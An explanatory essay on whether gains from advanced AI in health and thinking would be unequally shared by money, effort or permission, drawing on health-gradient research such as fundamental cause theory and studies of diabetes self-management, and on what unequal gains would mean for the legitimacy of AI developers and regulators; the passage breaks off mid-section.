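# Who would gain from advanced AI in health and thinking, and what unequal gains would do to its legitimacy

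## What could be unequally shared, and what legitimacy means

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can hold a conversation, reason through a problem, interpret a medical scan or carry out parts of scientific research. It could improve people's health and help them learn and think. Even if these benefits are large, they may be shared unequally. A medicine can save many lives and still reach rich patients years before poor ones, and a free tutoring program does little for a pupil who never uses it. People who see the gains go to others may stop accepting the authority of those who build and regulate the technology.

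### The gains at stake

The possible gains in health are better diagnosis and advice, new treatments, and more years of healthy life. The possible gains in thinking are faster learning and better decisions. For example, AI could adjust a lesson to what a pupil has misunderstood, or help someone compare two job offers.

These gains are at very different stages. Anyone with a phone and a chatbot can already ask for medical advice or a maths lesson. Treatments take longer because a candidate drug has to go through years of trials in people. China's drug regulator has given conditional approval to Mprosevir, a tablet for adults with mild to moderate COVID-19. *Primer fármaco innovador de China desarrollado con ayuda de la IA* (2026) describes it as the country's first innovative drug developed with help from AI. In the United States, no AI-discovered drug had full approval from the Food and Drug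 Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in early 2027, though whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug".

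Much longer lives are more speculative still. In *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, the philosopher Blake (2025) writes that it is at least possible that gene therapies and other new medicines will let some people alive today live longer than anyone has before. He asks what would happen if such therapies raised life expectancy from 80 to 160 and went mostly to the wealthy. He is discussing medicine in general, not AI, but his example shows how much could be at stake if access depended on wealth.

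### Direct and downstream access

A person has direct access to AI when she can use a model herself, for instance by asking a chatbot what her blood test means. She has downstream access when she can get a product of AI without using the model.

Mprosevir is an example of downstream access. 刘 (2026), in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, describes how a team at Westlake University in Hangzhou found the drug. The team screened a library of 49 billion compounds for molecules that might block an enzyme the coronavirus needs to copy itself. That left more than 100 candidates, which chemists would traditionally have made and tested one at a time. An AI model built for that enzyme picked out nine, and six of them blocked it strongly. The team then spent two years improving the best molecule, feeding each round of laboratory results back into the model. A patient can take the tablet without having any of these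 tools, but she still needs everything else that brings a medicine to her, and AI has changed that less. Huang Jing, a professor on the team, told 刘 that AI has cut costs but has not yet transformed drug development as a whole.

The distinction has a precedent in research on older technologies. *Innovative technologies and social inequalities in health* (Weiss, Rydland and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 studies and sorted health technologies by who controls access to them and who operates them. People find and use health websites on their own. A doctor has to prescribe HIV drugs, but patients take the pills themselves. Professionals both control access to heart surgery and perform it. AI can reach patients in any of these ways: through a chatbot, a pill that AI helped to find, or hospital software that helps a radiologist read a scan. Patients can benefit from the pill or the scan without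 using AI themselves, so a survey of who uses chatbots cannot show who will benefit from either.

### Price, effort and permission

Three kinds of barrier can stand between a person and a benefit.

A price barrier is whatever keeps people from a benefit because they cannot pay for it or lack insurance that does.

An effort barrier is the time, skill and persistence a person must put in before a technology helps them. In medicine, much of this effort goes into adherence, or following a prescribed treatment closely. Effort also matters when people look for information. Weiss and colleagues reviewed a study of young adults who all searched the internet for health information. Those of higher social position tended to explore related conditions and symptoms, while those of lower position tended to cut the search short by ruling topics out.

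A permission barrier is a developer's or government's rule about who may use a technology, regardless of what they can pay. Drug approval is one example. The FDA has not yet decided whether to approve zasocitinib, so Americans cannot buy it at a pharmacy. A developer creates a similar barrier through restricted release, offering a model only to selected users, either for a time or indefinitely. There can be good reasons for such rules, such as protecting patients from medicines that do not work.

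A hypothetical warehouse worker in her fifties has been short of breath for a year, and her clinic cannot say why. A strong AI model might work it out from her scans and records, but she cannot afford the subscription. A cheaper model might still help if she collected her records from three hospitals, described her symptoms carefully and checked the answers after her night shifts. The developer's best medical model would do most of that work for her, but the company offers it only to approved hospitals, and hers is not one of them. Even if she gets a diagnosis and AI has helped to find a drug for her disease, her insurer may refuse to pay, the treatment may require daily pills and monthly blood tests, and her country's regulator may not have approved it yet.

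Removing one barrier doesn't help her if another remains. If the developer made its model free, she would still need an approved hospital. Money can reduce the effort required, since a richer patient could hire a private doctor to gather the records and question the model. It helps less when the barrier is permission, though a rich patient can sometimes travel to a country with different rules.

### The health gradient

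New technologies arrive in societies where health is already unequal. *Social determinants of health* (2025), a World Health Organization fact sheet, describes how people's health is worse the lower their income, the fewer their years of education and the more deprived the area they live in. This pattern is called the health gradient. Each group is a little healthier than the one below it, so the inequality is not only between the poor and everyone else.

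Deaths from coronary heart disease in England show the steps. *Unequal Trends in Coronary Heart Disease Mortality by Socioeconomic Circumstances, England 1982–2006* (Bajekal, Scholes and colleagues, 2013) divided the country's small areas into five equal groups by deprivation and followed the same areas throughout the period. The table gives yearly deaths per 100,000 men aged 35 and over, adjusted for age.

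| Areas | 1982 | 2006 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least deprived fifth | 577.8 | 202.1 | 65.0% |
| Second fifth | 645.8 | 232.1 | 64.1% |
| Middle fifth | 702.5 | 263.6 | 62.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 778.3 | 310.8 | 60.1% |
| Most deprived fifth | 878.3 | 391.7 | 55.4% |

Life expectancy follows the same pattern elsewhere. *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014* (2016) used 1.4 billion tax records and found that longevity rose with income throughout the income distribution. The richest 1% of men lived 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1%, and for women the difference was 10.1 years. Life expectancy also rises with education. *Chronic Disease and Disability in the United States* reports that college graduates outlive people with some college education, who outlive high school graduates.

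Medical bills alone don't easily explain the gradient. *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* (Hagen, Laun and colleagues, 2025) found that the life expectancy gap between men at the top and bottom of the income distribution grew from 3.5 years in the 1960s to 10.9 years in the 2010s, even though Sweden has tax-funded health care. The gap grew even in the decades when incomes were becoming more equal. Hagen, Laun and colleagues suspect that richer people took up healthier habits faster. Fundamental cause theory offers the broader explanation that money, knowledge, power and connections keep producing health gaps even as diseases and treatments change.

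### Absolute and relative gaps

Whether a technology has widened a gap between two groups can depend on how one measures the gap. The absolute gap is the difference between the groups' outcomes, and the relative gap is their ratio.

Suppose that each year 20 of every 1,000 people in a rich group die, and 40 of every 1,000 in a poor group. A new treatment lowers the rates to 10 and 30. The absolute gap is still 20 deaths per 1,000, but the ratio of the poor group's rate to the rich group's has risen from 2 to 3. This is because preventing 10 deaths per 1,000 in each group halves the rich group's death rate but cuts the poor group's by only a quarter.

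The absolute gap shrinks when the poor group's rate falls by more deaths per 1,000 than the rich group's. The relative gap shrinks only when the poor group's rate falls by a larger percentage. To keep the ratio at 2 in this example, the poor group's rate would have had to fall to 20, which means preventing twice as many deaths per 1,000 among the poor as among the rich.

Absolute and relative inequality can move in opposite directions, as they did in England. Between 1982 and 2006, heart-disease deaths fell by about 487 per 100,000 among men in the most deprived areas and by about 376 in the least deprived. The absolute gap therefore narrowed by more than a third, from 300.5 to 189.5 deaths per 100,000. But the percentage fall was larger in the least deprived areas, so the ratio between the two death rates rose from 1.52 to 1.94. A minister who said inequality had fallen and a critic who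 said it had grown could both be right.

Researchers disagree about which measure should count. *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education* reports that Mackenbach and colleagues would call a smaller absolute gap a success, because relative gaps are harder to reduce while health is improving. The same paper notes that relative inequalities in mortality have nonetheless improved in both Great Britain and the United States. Ratios can also mislead when deaths are few. *The impact of alcohol taxation increase on all-cause mortality inequalities in Lithuania* notes that a ratio of 1.8 for a rare cause of death may matter less to public health than a ratio of 1.2 for a common one. It is safest to report the absolute and relative gaps along with the overall death rate, since *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* found that both gaps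 tend to shift as that rate changes.

### Two senses of legitimacy

An unequal outcome raises the question of whether those who made the decisions that led to it were legitimate. Legitimacy can mean having the right to decide (the normative sense) or being accepted as having that right (the descriptive sense). *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) illustrates the difference with the World Trade Organization. People who argue over whether it is legitimate usually know that opinion is divided, and are arguing about whether it has the right to make rules. The sociologist Max Weber used the word descriptively, for the beliefs that make people willing to obey.

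An institution can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. A company could win wide public trust by hiding what it does, and a regulator with a sound legal mandate could be deeply unpopular. The two senses also call for different evidence, since a good opinion poll can show whether people accept an institution but not whether they are right to.

Legitimacy in the normative sense also differs from justice. Buchanan and Keohane argue against demanding that an institution be fully just before it may rule, because people disagree too much about what justice requires and because progress towards justice itself needs working institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls and Philip Pettit both think an institution can be legitimate but unjust. Rawls thinks a just institution is always legitimate, whereas Pettit thinks a state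 could impose a just social order in the wrong way and be illegitimate for that reason. On either view, unfair gains from AI would not by themselves show that the people developing it have no right to do so.

The legitimacy of AI is also separate from that of the companies that build it and the public bodies that govern it. A person may like AI and use it every day, but distrust the companies and want stronger public bodies. Another may fear AI and trust neither the companies nor the public bodies. Pollsters who ask only about "AI" cannot distinguish these attitudes.

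In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) explains why people may support the technology without supporting its makers. Social media gave far more people a chance to speak and organise, yet the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules. In his view, companies' careful policies and appeal boards cannot replace a mandate from a political community. Public agencies have such a mandate but can damage it by automating decisions without giving reasons or a real chance to appeal. His argument is conceptual and does not measure how often any of this happens, but it suggests that companies and governments could lose support for different reasons.

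Any strain that inequality puts on these institutions will depend on who actually gains from advanced AI, and there are four main answers:

- People with money and education will gain most, because they can pay for the best tools and treatments and already know how to use them.
- People who put in effort will gain most, because AI makes expertise cheap and leaves persistence as the thing in short supply.
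- People with permission will gain most, because developers and governments will decide who may use the strongest systems.
- Nearly everyone will gain, because prices will fall and new discoveries will reach even people who never use an AI model.

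## The case that money and education decide who gains

As American medicine improved in the twentieth century, the gap in death rates between more and less educated people widened. *Health Inequality, Education and Medical Innovation* (Glied and Lleras-Muney, 2003) reports that between 1960 and 1986, the age-adjusted death rate of white men who had attended college fell from 5.7 to 2.8 per 1,000, while the rate for white men who had not finished high school fell only from 9 to 7.6. The gap grew from 3.3 to 4.8 deaths per 1,000, and the ratio of the two rates rose from about 1.6 to 2.7.

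AI could repeat this pattern even if the rich don't hoard it, because people with more money, knowledge and useful friends tend to hear of a new treatment sooner, get it sooner and use it better. A government can take away one of their advantages, for instance by making the treatment free, but they keep the rest.

### Fundamental cause theory

This is the idea behind fundamental cause theory, which the American sociologists Link and Phelan developed. In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (1995), they argued that epidemiologists pay too much attention to individual risk factors, such as diet and cholesterol, and too little to the social conditions behind them. They wanted to explain why people of lower socioeconomic status (roughly, those with less income, less education and lower-ranking jobs) keep dying younger, a pattern that, according to Phelan and Link (2015), has lasted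 for centuries. If dirty water had been the only reason poor people died sooner, clean water should have closed the gap.

Vanthomme, Vandenheede and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of educational inequalities in site-specific cancer mortality among Belgian men*, list the four features that make a social condition a fundamental cause of unequal health:

1. It influences many diseases, so a cure for one of them leaves most of the gap in place.
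2. It works through many risk factors. People of low status are more likely to smoke, for example, but also more likely to do hazardous work.
3. It involves resources that people can use to lower their risk of disease.
4. Its link with health reappears over time, as new risks and treatments replace old ones.

The link reappears because people can use these resources against whatever threatens their health. Money that once paid for a house with clean water can now pay for a second opinion on a scan. Knowledge works the same way. Vanthomme and colleagues describe how smoking was at first more common among people of high status. In the 1950s and 1960s researchers showed that it causes lung cancer, and the pattern reversed as the news spread. Deaths from lung cancer, once more common among people of high status, are now more common among people of low status.

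The theory also implies that gaps should be widest for causes of death that people can prevent or treat. Suppose a lawyer and a cleaner both have an untreatable disease. The lawyer's money and contacts are of little use, and the two have similar chances of dying from it. Then someone develops a treatment. The lawyer reads about it, knows a doctor who can refer her to the right specialist, and can take time off for the appointments. Her chance of dying falls first. The cleaner may benefit too, but later or less, so a gap opens between them.

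### Preventable and unpreventable deaths

Phelan, Link and colleagues (2004), in *"Fundamental Causes" of Social Inequalities in Mortality*, tested this prediction by tracking deaths over nine years among 370,930 people who had answered a large American household survey. They sorted the deaths by how preventable the cause was. As they expected, socioeconomic status was more weakly linked to death from less preventable causes. This is hard to explain if poorer people are simply frailer, since frailty should also raise their risk of dying from those causes.

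The Belgian study shows the pattern in more detail. Vanthomme and colleagues linked the country's 2001 census to its death records and counted cancer deaths among men aged 50 to 79 up to 2008. The table gives yearly deaths per 100,000 men for some of the cancers. The ratios come from a separate calculation that also adjusts for region and migrant background.

| Cancer | Can behaviour or medicine prevent many of the deaths? | Low education | High education | Adjusted ratio |
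|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | Behaviour | 286.1 | 134.4 | 2.23 |
| Head and neck | Behaviour | 33.4 | 18.7 | 1.95 |
| Bladder | Medicine | 25.3 | 17.8 | 1.49 |
| Prostate | Medicine | 47.7 | 43.7 | 1.11 |
| Melanoma and other skin | Medicine | 5.8 | 6.4 | 0.89 |
| Pancreas | Neither | 33.8 | 33.5 | 1.07 |

Pancreatic cancer, which neither habits nor doctors do much to stop, killed men of high and low education at almost the same rate. Lung cancer killed less educated men at more than twice the rate of the more educated. So far this is what Link and Phelan would expect.

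But the widest gaps are in cancers that men avoid mainly by not smoking or drinking. The gaps are smaller where avoiding death depends mostly on medical care, and there is no clear gap for skin cancer. Mackenbach (2014) led a similar comparison across 19 European countries. Relative gaps were again largest for deaths that people could avoid by changing their behaviour, and smaller for deaths that medical care could prevent. These results suggest a wide gap if AI improves health mainly through better advice about how to live. They are less worrying if it does so mainly through drugs that doctors prescribe.

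### Why faster progress could widen the gap

Glied and Lleras-Muney put the argument into a simple model. Medical technology improves at a rate λ, so the best available at time t is T₀e^(λt). Nobody gets it immediately. A person with education e lags w(e) years behind, and the technology she actually has is

A = T₀e^(λ(t − w(e))).

The key assumption is that w falls as education rises. The health benefit of a little more schooling is then −w′(e) · λ · A · ∂H/∂A, where H is health and ∂H/∂A is how much health improves with better technology. This benefit rises with λ, so schooling improves health more when medicine is advancing faster. If medicine stopped advancing, everyone would eventually catch up and this source of inequality would disappear.

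Suppose that less educated people get each advance ten years later than more educated people. If technology improves by 2% a year, the more educated group has technology about 1.22 times as good (e^0.2). If AI tripled the rate of progress to 6%, both groups would gain faster, but the ratio would rise to 1.82 (e^0.6). To keep it at 1.22, the delay would have to shrink to a little over three years. Whether AI widens the gap in this model depends on whether it speeds up discovery more than adoption.

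HIV is a useful test because the disease was new. Glied and Lleras-Muney write that it was at first concentrated among gay men, 67% of whom had a college degree. After scientists worked out how the virus spread, new infections among the gay men in the largest study fell from 20.8% of those at risk in 1982 to 2.1% in 1983. Among people who injected drugs, infections stayed at or above the levels researchers had projected. Effective combination drugs arrived in the mid-1990s. By 1996, 49% of infected college graduates had used them, against 22% of infected people who had not finished high school. By 1998 the figures were 79% and 65%. The better educated got the drugs first, but the gap narrowed from 27 percentage points to 14 in two years.

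The pattern in one disease could be chance, so Glied and Lleras-Muney also compared many. The first version of their paper covered 55 diseases in a national health survey and 81 types of cancer in a cancer registry. They measured medical progress in several ways, including the number of new drug ingredients the FDA had approved for each cancer and the yearly change in each disease's death rate. Most of the results supported their hypothesis. In a later version, they measured progress by the number of active drug ingredients available for each disease. More educated people had a larger survival advantage in diseases where medicine had progressed more, and recent progress mattered more than older progress. This is what we would expect if gaps open when a treatment appears and shrink as less educated people catch up.

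Gaps can also open before anyone adopts a new technology, because researchers choose which illnesses to work on. Cutler and Meara studied infant deaths in the United States between 1983 and 1998. They found that innovators concentrated on the conditions most common in the population as a whole, which widened the gap in deaths between majority and minority groups. AI could have the same effect if companies aim it at the largest groups of patients.

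### Who takes the newer drugs

Lleras-Muney and Lichtenberg (2002), in *The Effect of Education on Medical Technology Adoption*, examined whether educated people use newer medicines. They calculated how long ago the FDA had first approved the active ingredients in 163,081 prescriptions filled by 12,431 American adults in 1997. The average was 25 years. They then compared people with the same kind of illness, adjusting for income and insurance.

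Each extra year of schooling was associated with taking drugs that were 0.16 years newer, so someone with a four-year college degree would be taking drugs only about eight months newer than an otherwise similar person who stopped after high school. Private insurance was associated with drugs 1.6 years newer, the same difference as ten extra years of schooling. On these numbers, the price barrier matters a good deal more than education.

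More educated people used newer drugs only if they bought drugs repeatedly for the same condition. Education had no detectable effect for people with one prescription, but among those with seven or more, each additional year of schooling was associated with drugs that were 0.27 years newer. Lleras-Muney and Lichtenberg think that educated patients learn more from experience, perhaps by noticing that a drug isn't working and asking for another. The evidence for this is mixed, because they found the effect for high blood pressure but not for diabetes or depression, which also give patients plenty of time to learn.

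It is also unclear how much these differences matter for health. Lleras-Muney and Lichtenberg cite evidence that less educated people benefit more from new drugs when they get them. They also suspect that the education gap would have been much larger without Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes.

### Does education stand for something else?

People who stay in school longer may also be more intelligent or more patient. Either trait could lead someone both to finish college and to look after her health, even if college itself had no effect on her health. Lleras-Muney and Lichtenberg acknowledge this. Adding wages as a rough measure of ability did not change their results, but they had no good way to rule out patience as an explanation.

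Compulsory schooling laws can help researchers separate the effect of schooling on health from the effects of ability and patience. Early in the twentieth century, American states changed their rules on schooling and child labour at different times, so two children of equal ability and patience could get different amounts of schooling because of where and when they were born. Mazumder (2008) explains that this method works if the laws affected health only through schooling. Lleras-Muney used it in a separate study and found that the extra schooling greatly reduced deaths in the 1960s and 1970s. Glied and Lleras-Muney used it in the later version of their paper, so differences in ability or patience cannot easily explain their result.

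Begerow and Jürges (2021), in *Does compulsory schooling affect health?*, write that it is still unclear how much of the link between education and health is causal. This may not matter much for predicting who will gain from AI, since the same people would gain either way, but it matters more for policy. Governments could narrow the gap by keeping people in education longer if schooling itself helps. This would do little if schooling is mostly a sign of patience, in which case the people willing to put in effort would gain most.

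### What free care did in Scotland

If money alone explained the gap in deaths that doctors can prevent, free health care should remove most of it. In *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland*, McMinn, Seaman and colleagues (2020) tested this in a country where the National Health Service treats everyone. They used records on about 307,000 people to study deaths between the ages of 35 and 74. They counted a death as amenable if timely and effective care could have prevented it, but left out deaths from coronary heart disease because experts disagree about how many of them care can prevent.

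Men at the bottom of the occupational scale were 1.8 times as likely as men at the top to die an amenable death in 1991–2000, and 2.5 times as likely in 2001–2010. When men were compared by education, the ratio hardly changed, from 3.7 to 3.6, while the absolute gap fell from 361 to 245 deaths per 100,000. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The occupational figures leave out about a third of the men's deaths and nearly half of the women's, mostly because the person had no job that the researchers could classify, so they probably miss some of the most disadvantaged people.

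The gap is not in doubt. One would hope it would be smaller for amenable deaths than for deaths in general if free care reached everyone equally well, but it was not clearly smaller. McMinn and colleagues think that people still need knowledge, confidence and support to get the best out of a free service. The study cannot show how large the gap would have been if patients had had to pay, and free care may have prevented a much worse one.

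### When the gradient began

The evidence that is hardest for the theory to explain comes from southern Sweden. *When Did the Health Gradient Emerge?* (Bengtsson, Dribe and Helgertz, 2020) followed adults in five parishes from 1813 to 2015, adding the port town of Landskrona from 1922. If higher status has always protected people, the health gradient should be visible throughout that period.

In 1813–1864, unskilled men had a higher death rate than men in low-skilled jobs, but so, if anything, did professionals and senior managers. Between 1920 and 1949, class made almost no difference to death rates for either sex. A steady class gradient in death rates appeared among women only after 1950 and among men only after 1970. By 1990–2015, unskilled men had a death rate 55% higher than male professionals and managers, and for women the gap was 56%.

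Supporters of the theory can partly answer this with a newer version, described by Bengtsson and colleagues, in which status makes little difference to a disease until people learn how to prevent or treat it. High-status groups then pull ahead, and others later catch up. That would explain the lack of a gradient in the early nineteenth century, when doctors could do little. But adult death rates in Sweden began a lasting fall around 1850, so people were evidently benefiting from something, and the newer version does not explain why no steady class gradient appeared for another century.

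Some advances in that period spread evenly, so a new treatment does not have to favour people with money and education. Sweden made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1816, and vaccination rates differed little between classes. In the early 1940s sulfa drugs quickly cut deaths from pneumonia. They were very cheap, and Bengtsson and colleagues report no evidence that class affected who used them or how well they worked.

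Bengtsson and colleagues also doubt that health care caused the modern gradient. Better care should have affected men and women at about the same time, yet the gradient appeared among women some twenty years earlier. They think habits and work stress are more likely causes. The middle and upper classes smoked more than others until the 1940s and were the first to stop when the dangers became widely known. Research in Denmark supports this doubt. Sciencenews.dk's *Surprising reasons for inequality in life expectancy* puts average lifespans in 2014 at 84 years for the richest third of Danes and 75 for the poorest third. The gap had been growing, but the researchers found that better heart treatment had not benefited the rich more than the poor.

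Link and Phelan's theory is therefore too strong if it means that status always protects health. People with more money and education do better when staying healthy depends on what they know and do over many years, but their advantage is less reliable when a doctor can give everyone the same cheap drug.

### Unequal AI agents

Much of the benefit of AI depends on what the user knows and does, so using it seems more like quitting smoking than like taking a sulfa drug. AI agents are systems that can plan and carry out a task for someone with little supervision, such as comparing insurance plans or appealing a refused claim. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which access to agents can be unequal.

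**Availability** is whether a person can use an agent at all. An agent may be sold in her country and still be unavailable to her because she cannot afford it or because it works badly in her language.

**Quality** covers how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, and which other systems it can use. An agent that can log in to a hospital's booking system is more useful than one that can only explain how to book. Differences in access may persist even if good reasoning becomes cheap, because the companies that own the booking systems may still decide which agents to let in.

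**Quantity** is how many agents a person can run at once. Several can follow different leads, though Sharp and colleagues note that the benefit drops steeply when the agents are all alike.

Money affects all three. Developers can charge more for stronger reasoning or a wider set of tools, and running many agents costs more than running one. Suppose a developer charges $200 a month for its best service, or $2,400 a year. A warehouse worker who earns $30,000 would spend 8% of his income on it, and a surgeon who earns $300,000 would spend 0.8% of hers. If someone needed ten such subscriptions to run a large team of agents, they would cost $24,000 a year, which is 80% of the worker's income and 8% of the surgeon's.

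Agents differ from most medicines in how much a rich patient can gain by buying more. Taking ten times the normal dose of a blood pressure pill does her no good, but there may be no such limit with agents, especially in a contest. If two families want the last place at a specialist clinic, the one with the better agent may get it, and the other gains nothing from its agent, even if that agent would have seemed excellent a year earlier. Patients are not competing when they want to understand a blood test, so a poor patient who gets a correct explanation loses nothing if a rich one gets a longer explanation.

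Sharp and colleagues do not think wide inequality is inevitable. They expect most people to have basic agents and the most valuable uses to remain unequally distributed, but they note that the cost of running models has been falling and that a cheaper service may be good enough for most everyday tasks. Agents could help poorer people most where paperwork now keeps them from benefits they are entitled to. But people with no lawyer or family doctor may come to depend on their agents more, and would suffer more when a cheap one makes a mistake.

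AI also poses a problem for fundamental cause theory that a new pill does not, because a good AI model supplies knowledge, one of the flexible resources that give educated people their advantage. If it can give the cleaner the advice the lawyer would get from a friend who is a doctor, it reduces the lawyer's advantage. The theory would then predict a smaller gap between them, unless the cleaner needs much of the lawyer's education to ask the right questions and judge the answers.

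Sharp and colleagues make a conceptual argument, and they say that many of the effects they describe are still largely unmeasured. They suggest measuring how much better premium agents do than free ones on the same tasks, and how many people at each income level use agents.

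## The case that diligence decides who gains

Such measurements would show who has a good agent, but not what people do with it. Two diabetics can leave the same clinic with the same free insulin, and a year later only one has her blood sugar under control, because she tested it every morning and the other kept forgetting. On the diligence view, the effort barrier decides who benefits from most technologies once price no longer limits who has them.

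Research on who falls ill gives the view some initial support. In the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, people who joined in their fifties and early sixties were less likely to develop most chronic diseases over the next eight years if they had more schooling, though this was not true of cancer. Once researchers adjusted for schooling and earlier health, income and wealth made little or no difference. If rich people stayed healthy mainly by buying better care, their money should have mattered more. Education seems to bring some other advantage, perhaps that educated people look after themselves better.

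### Keeping to a treatment

In *Can patient self-management help explain the SES health gradient?*, Goldman and Smith (2002) argued that differences in how well patients manage their own treatment partly explain why people of higher socioeconomic status (SES) tend to be healthier. They studied people with HIV and people with diabetes because patients with these diseases do much of the treatment themselves.

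More educated HIV patients followed their drug therapy more closely, even after adjusting for other differences, and patients who followed it reported that their general health improved. For diabetes, Goldman and Smith used the Health and Retirement Study and took switching treatments as a sign of poor self-management. Less educated diabetics switched much more often, and their general health then got worse. This measure is questionable because a doctor may change a patient's treatment when her diabetes is already getting worse.

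Their best evidence comes from a randomised trial, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, researchers followed 1,441 patients, whose average age was 27, for a mean of 6.5 years. Patients on ordinary care injected insulin once or twice a day. Those on intensive care used an insulin pump or injected at least three times a day, and tested their blood sugar at least four times a day. Staff pressed them to keep to the treatment and saw them every week until it was stable.

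Before the trial began, less educated patients managed their diabetes less closely. Patients with a postgraduate degree tested their blood sugar 8.8 times a week, against 6.7 times for those with no more than a high school education. In the previous month, 4.3% of the first group and 9.2% of the second had missed an insulin injection. Goldman and Smith therefore expected the less educated to gain most from a regimen that made everyone manage their diabetes closely. The table shows the percentage of patients' haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) that has sugar attached. A higher percentage means worse control of blood sugar.

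| Education | Ordinary care, start | Ordinary care, end | Intensive care, start | Intensive care, end | Benefit of intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 8.42 | 8.88 | 8.04 | 7.18 | 1.31 |
| College degree or some college | 8.76 | 9.08 | 8.86 | 7.30 | 1.88 |
| High school or less | 8.96 | 9.59 | 8.93 | 7.43 | 2.14 |

The last column shows the difference between the changes under ordinary and intensive care. Among the least educated patients, the measure rose by 0.63 points on ordinary care and fell by 1.51 on intensive care, a benefit of 2.14 points. Postgraduates gained only 1.31 points, and the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

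Intensive care also narrowed the gap between the most and least educated patients from 0.89 to 0.25 points, while the gap among those on ordinary care grew from 0.54 to 0.71. The least educated patients on intensive care finished with much better control than the postgraduates on ordinary care, so the regimen mattered far more than the patient's education.

It is less clear that supervision was the reason. Patients on intensive care also got more insulin injections or a pump, and the trial did not test close supervision on its own. The least educated also started with worse blood sugar control than the postgraduates, so they had more room to improve. Patients with some college education started intensive care at almost the same level as the least educated, and their blood sugar fell by almost the same amount. Intensive care also made severe episodes of low blood sugar two to three times as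 common.

Diligence may also depend partly on skill. Goldman and Smith found that keeping to treatment was linked to abstract reasoning, including the ability to understand the future consequences of a decision, but not to household income or a better memory. A patient could be willing to follow her treatment and still struggle to see why a high reading today matters for her eyesight in twenty years.

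### Does self-management explain the gradient?

Even if educated people manage their illnesses better and good management improves health, self-management could still account for very little of the health gradient. The economist Maitra (2006), in *Can Patient Self-Management Explain the Health Gradient?*, used the same survey of older Americans to test whether it was an important reason for the gradient. If it were, the gap should shrink among people who manage their illnesses equally well, but it hardly changed. She also found that both of Goldman and Smith's links, from education to self-management and from self-management to health, depended on how one defined poor self-management.

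Maitra (2010), in an article with the same title, went further and argued that resources and insurance might matter more than compliance for patients with complex conditions. She concluded that self-management might play some part, but probably a small one. Smith and Goldman (2010) replied in the same issue with *Can patient self-management explain the health gradient? revisited*.

Goldman and Smith's links could be real even if Maitra is right about their importance. Suppose that over a few years health gets worse for 30% of less educated diabetics and 20% of more educated ones. Suppose also that less educated patients are 10 percentage points more likely to manage their illness badly, and that bad management raises the chance of getting worse by 10 percentage points. Both links would be worth knowing about, but self-management would account for only one point of the ten-point gap (10% of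 10 points).

Maitra's result could also understate the role of self-management. Switching treatments may be a poor measure of it, since a patient can stay on the same insulin for years and inject it carelessly. If so, adjusting for switching will not remove the full effect of self-management.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Goldman and Smith's original one. The trial is still good evidence that a demanding, closely supervised regimen can shrink an education gap in blood sugar control, but the survey is weak evidence that self-management explains much of the health gap between more and less educated people in general.

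Insurance may also affect how diligent people can be. *Socioeconomic Status and the Management of Chronic Conditions* (Zutshi, 2007) found large differences by income and race in how closely diabetics followed their treatment, and traced them mostly to education and gaps in insurance coverage. A woman who skips blood tests because she can't afford the strips will look careless in a survey.

### Diabetics with insurance

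One way to separate effort from price is to study patients who all have insurance and similar care. *Educational disparities in health behaviors among patients with diabetes* (Karter, Stevens and colleagues, 2007) reports such a study, part of the Translating Research Into Action for Diabetes (TRIAD) project. The researchers surveyed 8,763 diabetics who had been enrolled for at least 18 months in one of ten American health plans. Earlier research had found that access to care and quality of care in these plans were much the same for richer and poorer patients. The researchers asked patients about a habit only if it would clearly help them, so they asked only people on insulin about daily blood sugar tests.

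| Behaviour | Did not finish high school | College graduates | Clear difference by education? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 24.0% | 10.4% | Yes |
| Exercises regularly | 41.9% | 50.2% | Yes |
| Used a diabetes website, class or support group in the past year | 20.8% | 33.1% | Yes |
| Checks feet every day | 70.8% | 67.3% | No |
| Tests blood sugar every day | 71.6% | 77.1% | No |

Neither equal access nor better care produced equal habits. Karter and colleagues had expected smaller differences among patients whose doctors communicated well or whose health plans managed diabetes more actively, but they found much the same pattern.

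However, the education gaps were in smoking, exercise and looking for help, which depend more on a person's surroundings and her own decisions than the tasks doctors prescribe specifically for diabetes do. Among those tasks, less educated patients checked their feet about as often as graduates did, and the difference in blood sugar testing was small enough to be chance. It would therefore be odd to call them less diligent in general.

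Money mattered for some of these habits even though everyone had insurance. When Karter and colleagues adjusted for education and income together, the exercise gap by education was no longer clear. The gap by income remained, with 37% of people in the poorest households exercising regularly, compared with 56% in the richest. Richer people may have more free time or a safe park nearby. But the education gaps in smoking and in looking for help persisted among people with similar incomes.

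These are patients' own reports from a single survey, so they cannot show that education caused the differences. Requiring 18 months of continuous enrolment also left out people who had recently lost their insurance, and those people may find it hardest to keep up a routine.

### When skipping treatment makes sense

In a survey of 5,887 people with HIV, 16% said they had recently not taken their drugs as prescribed. The most common reasons were forgetting and side effects. A reminder might help someone who forgets, but it won't do much for a man who skips his pills because they make him too ill to lift boxes.

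Hamilton, Hincapié and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Innovation and Health Disparities*, argue that this second kind of problem helps explain why less educated men with HIV made less use of an effective treatment. The treatment, a combination of drugs from the mid-1990s known as highly active antiretroviral treatment (HAART), cut deaths sharply but could cause fatigue, diarrhoea and headaches. The study used records on 1,201 HIV-positive men in four American cities between 1991 and 2003.

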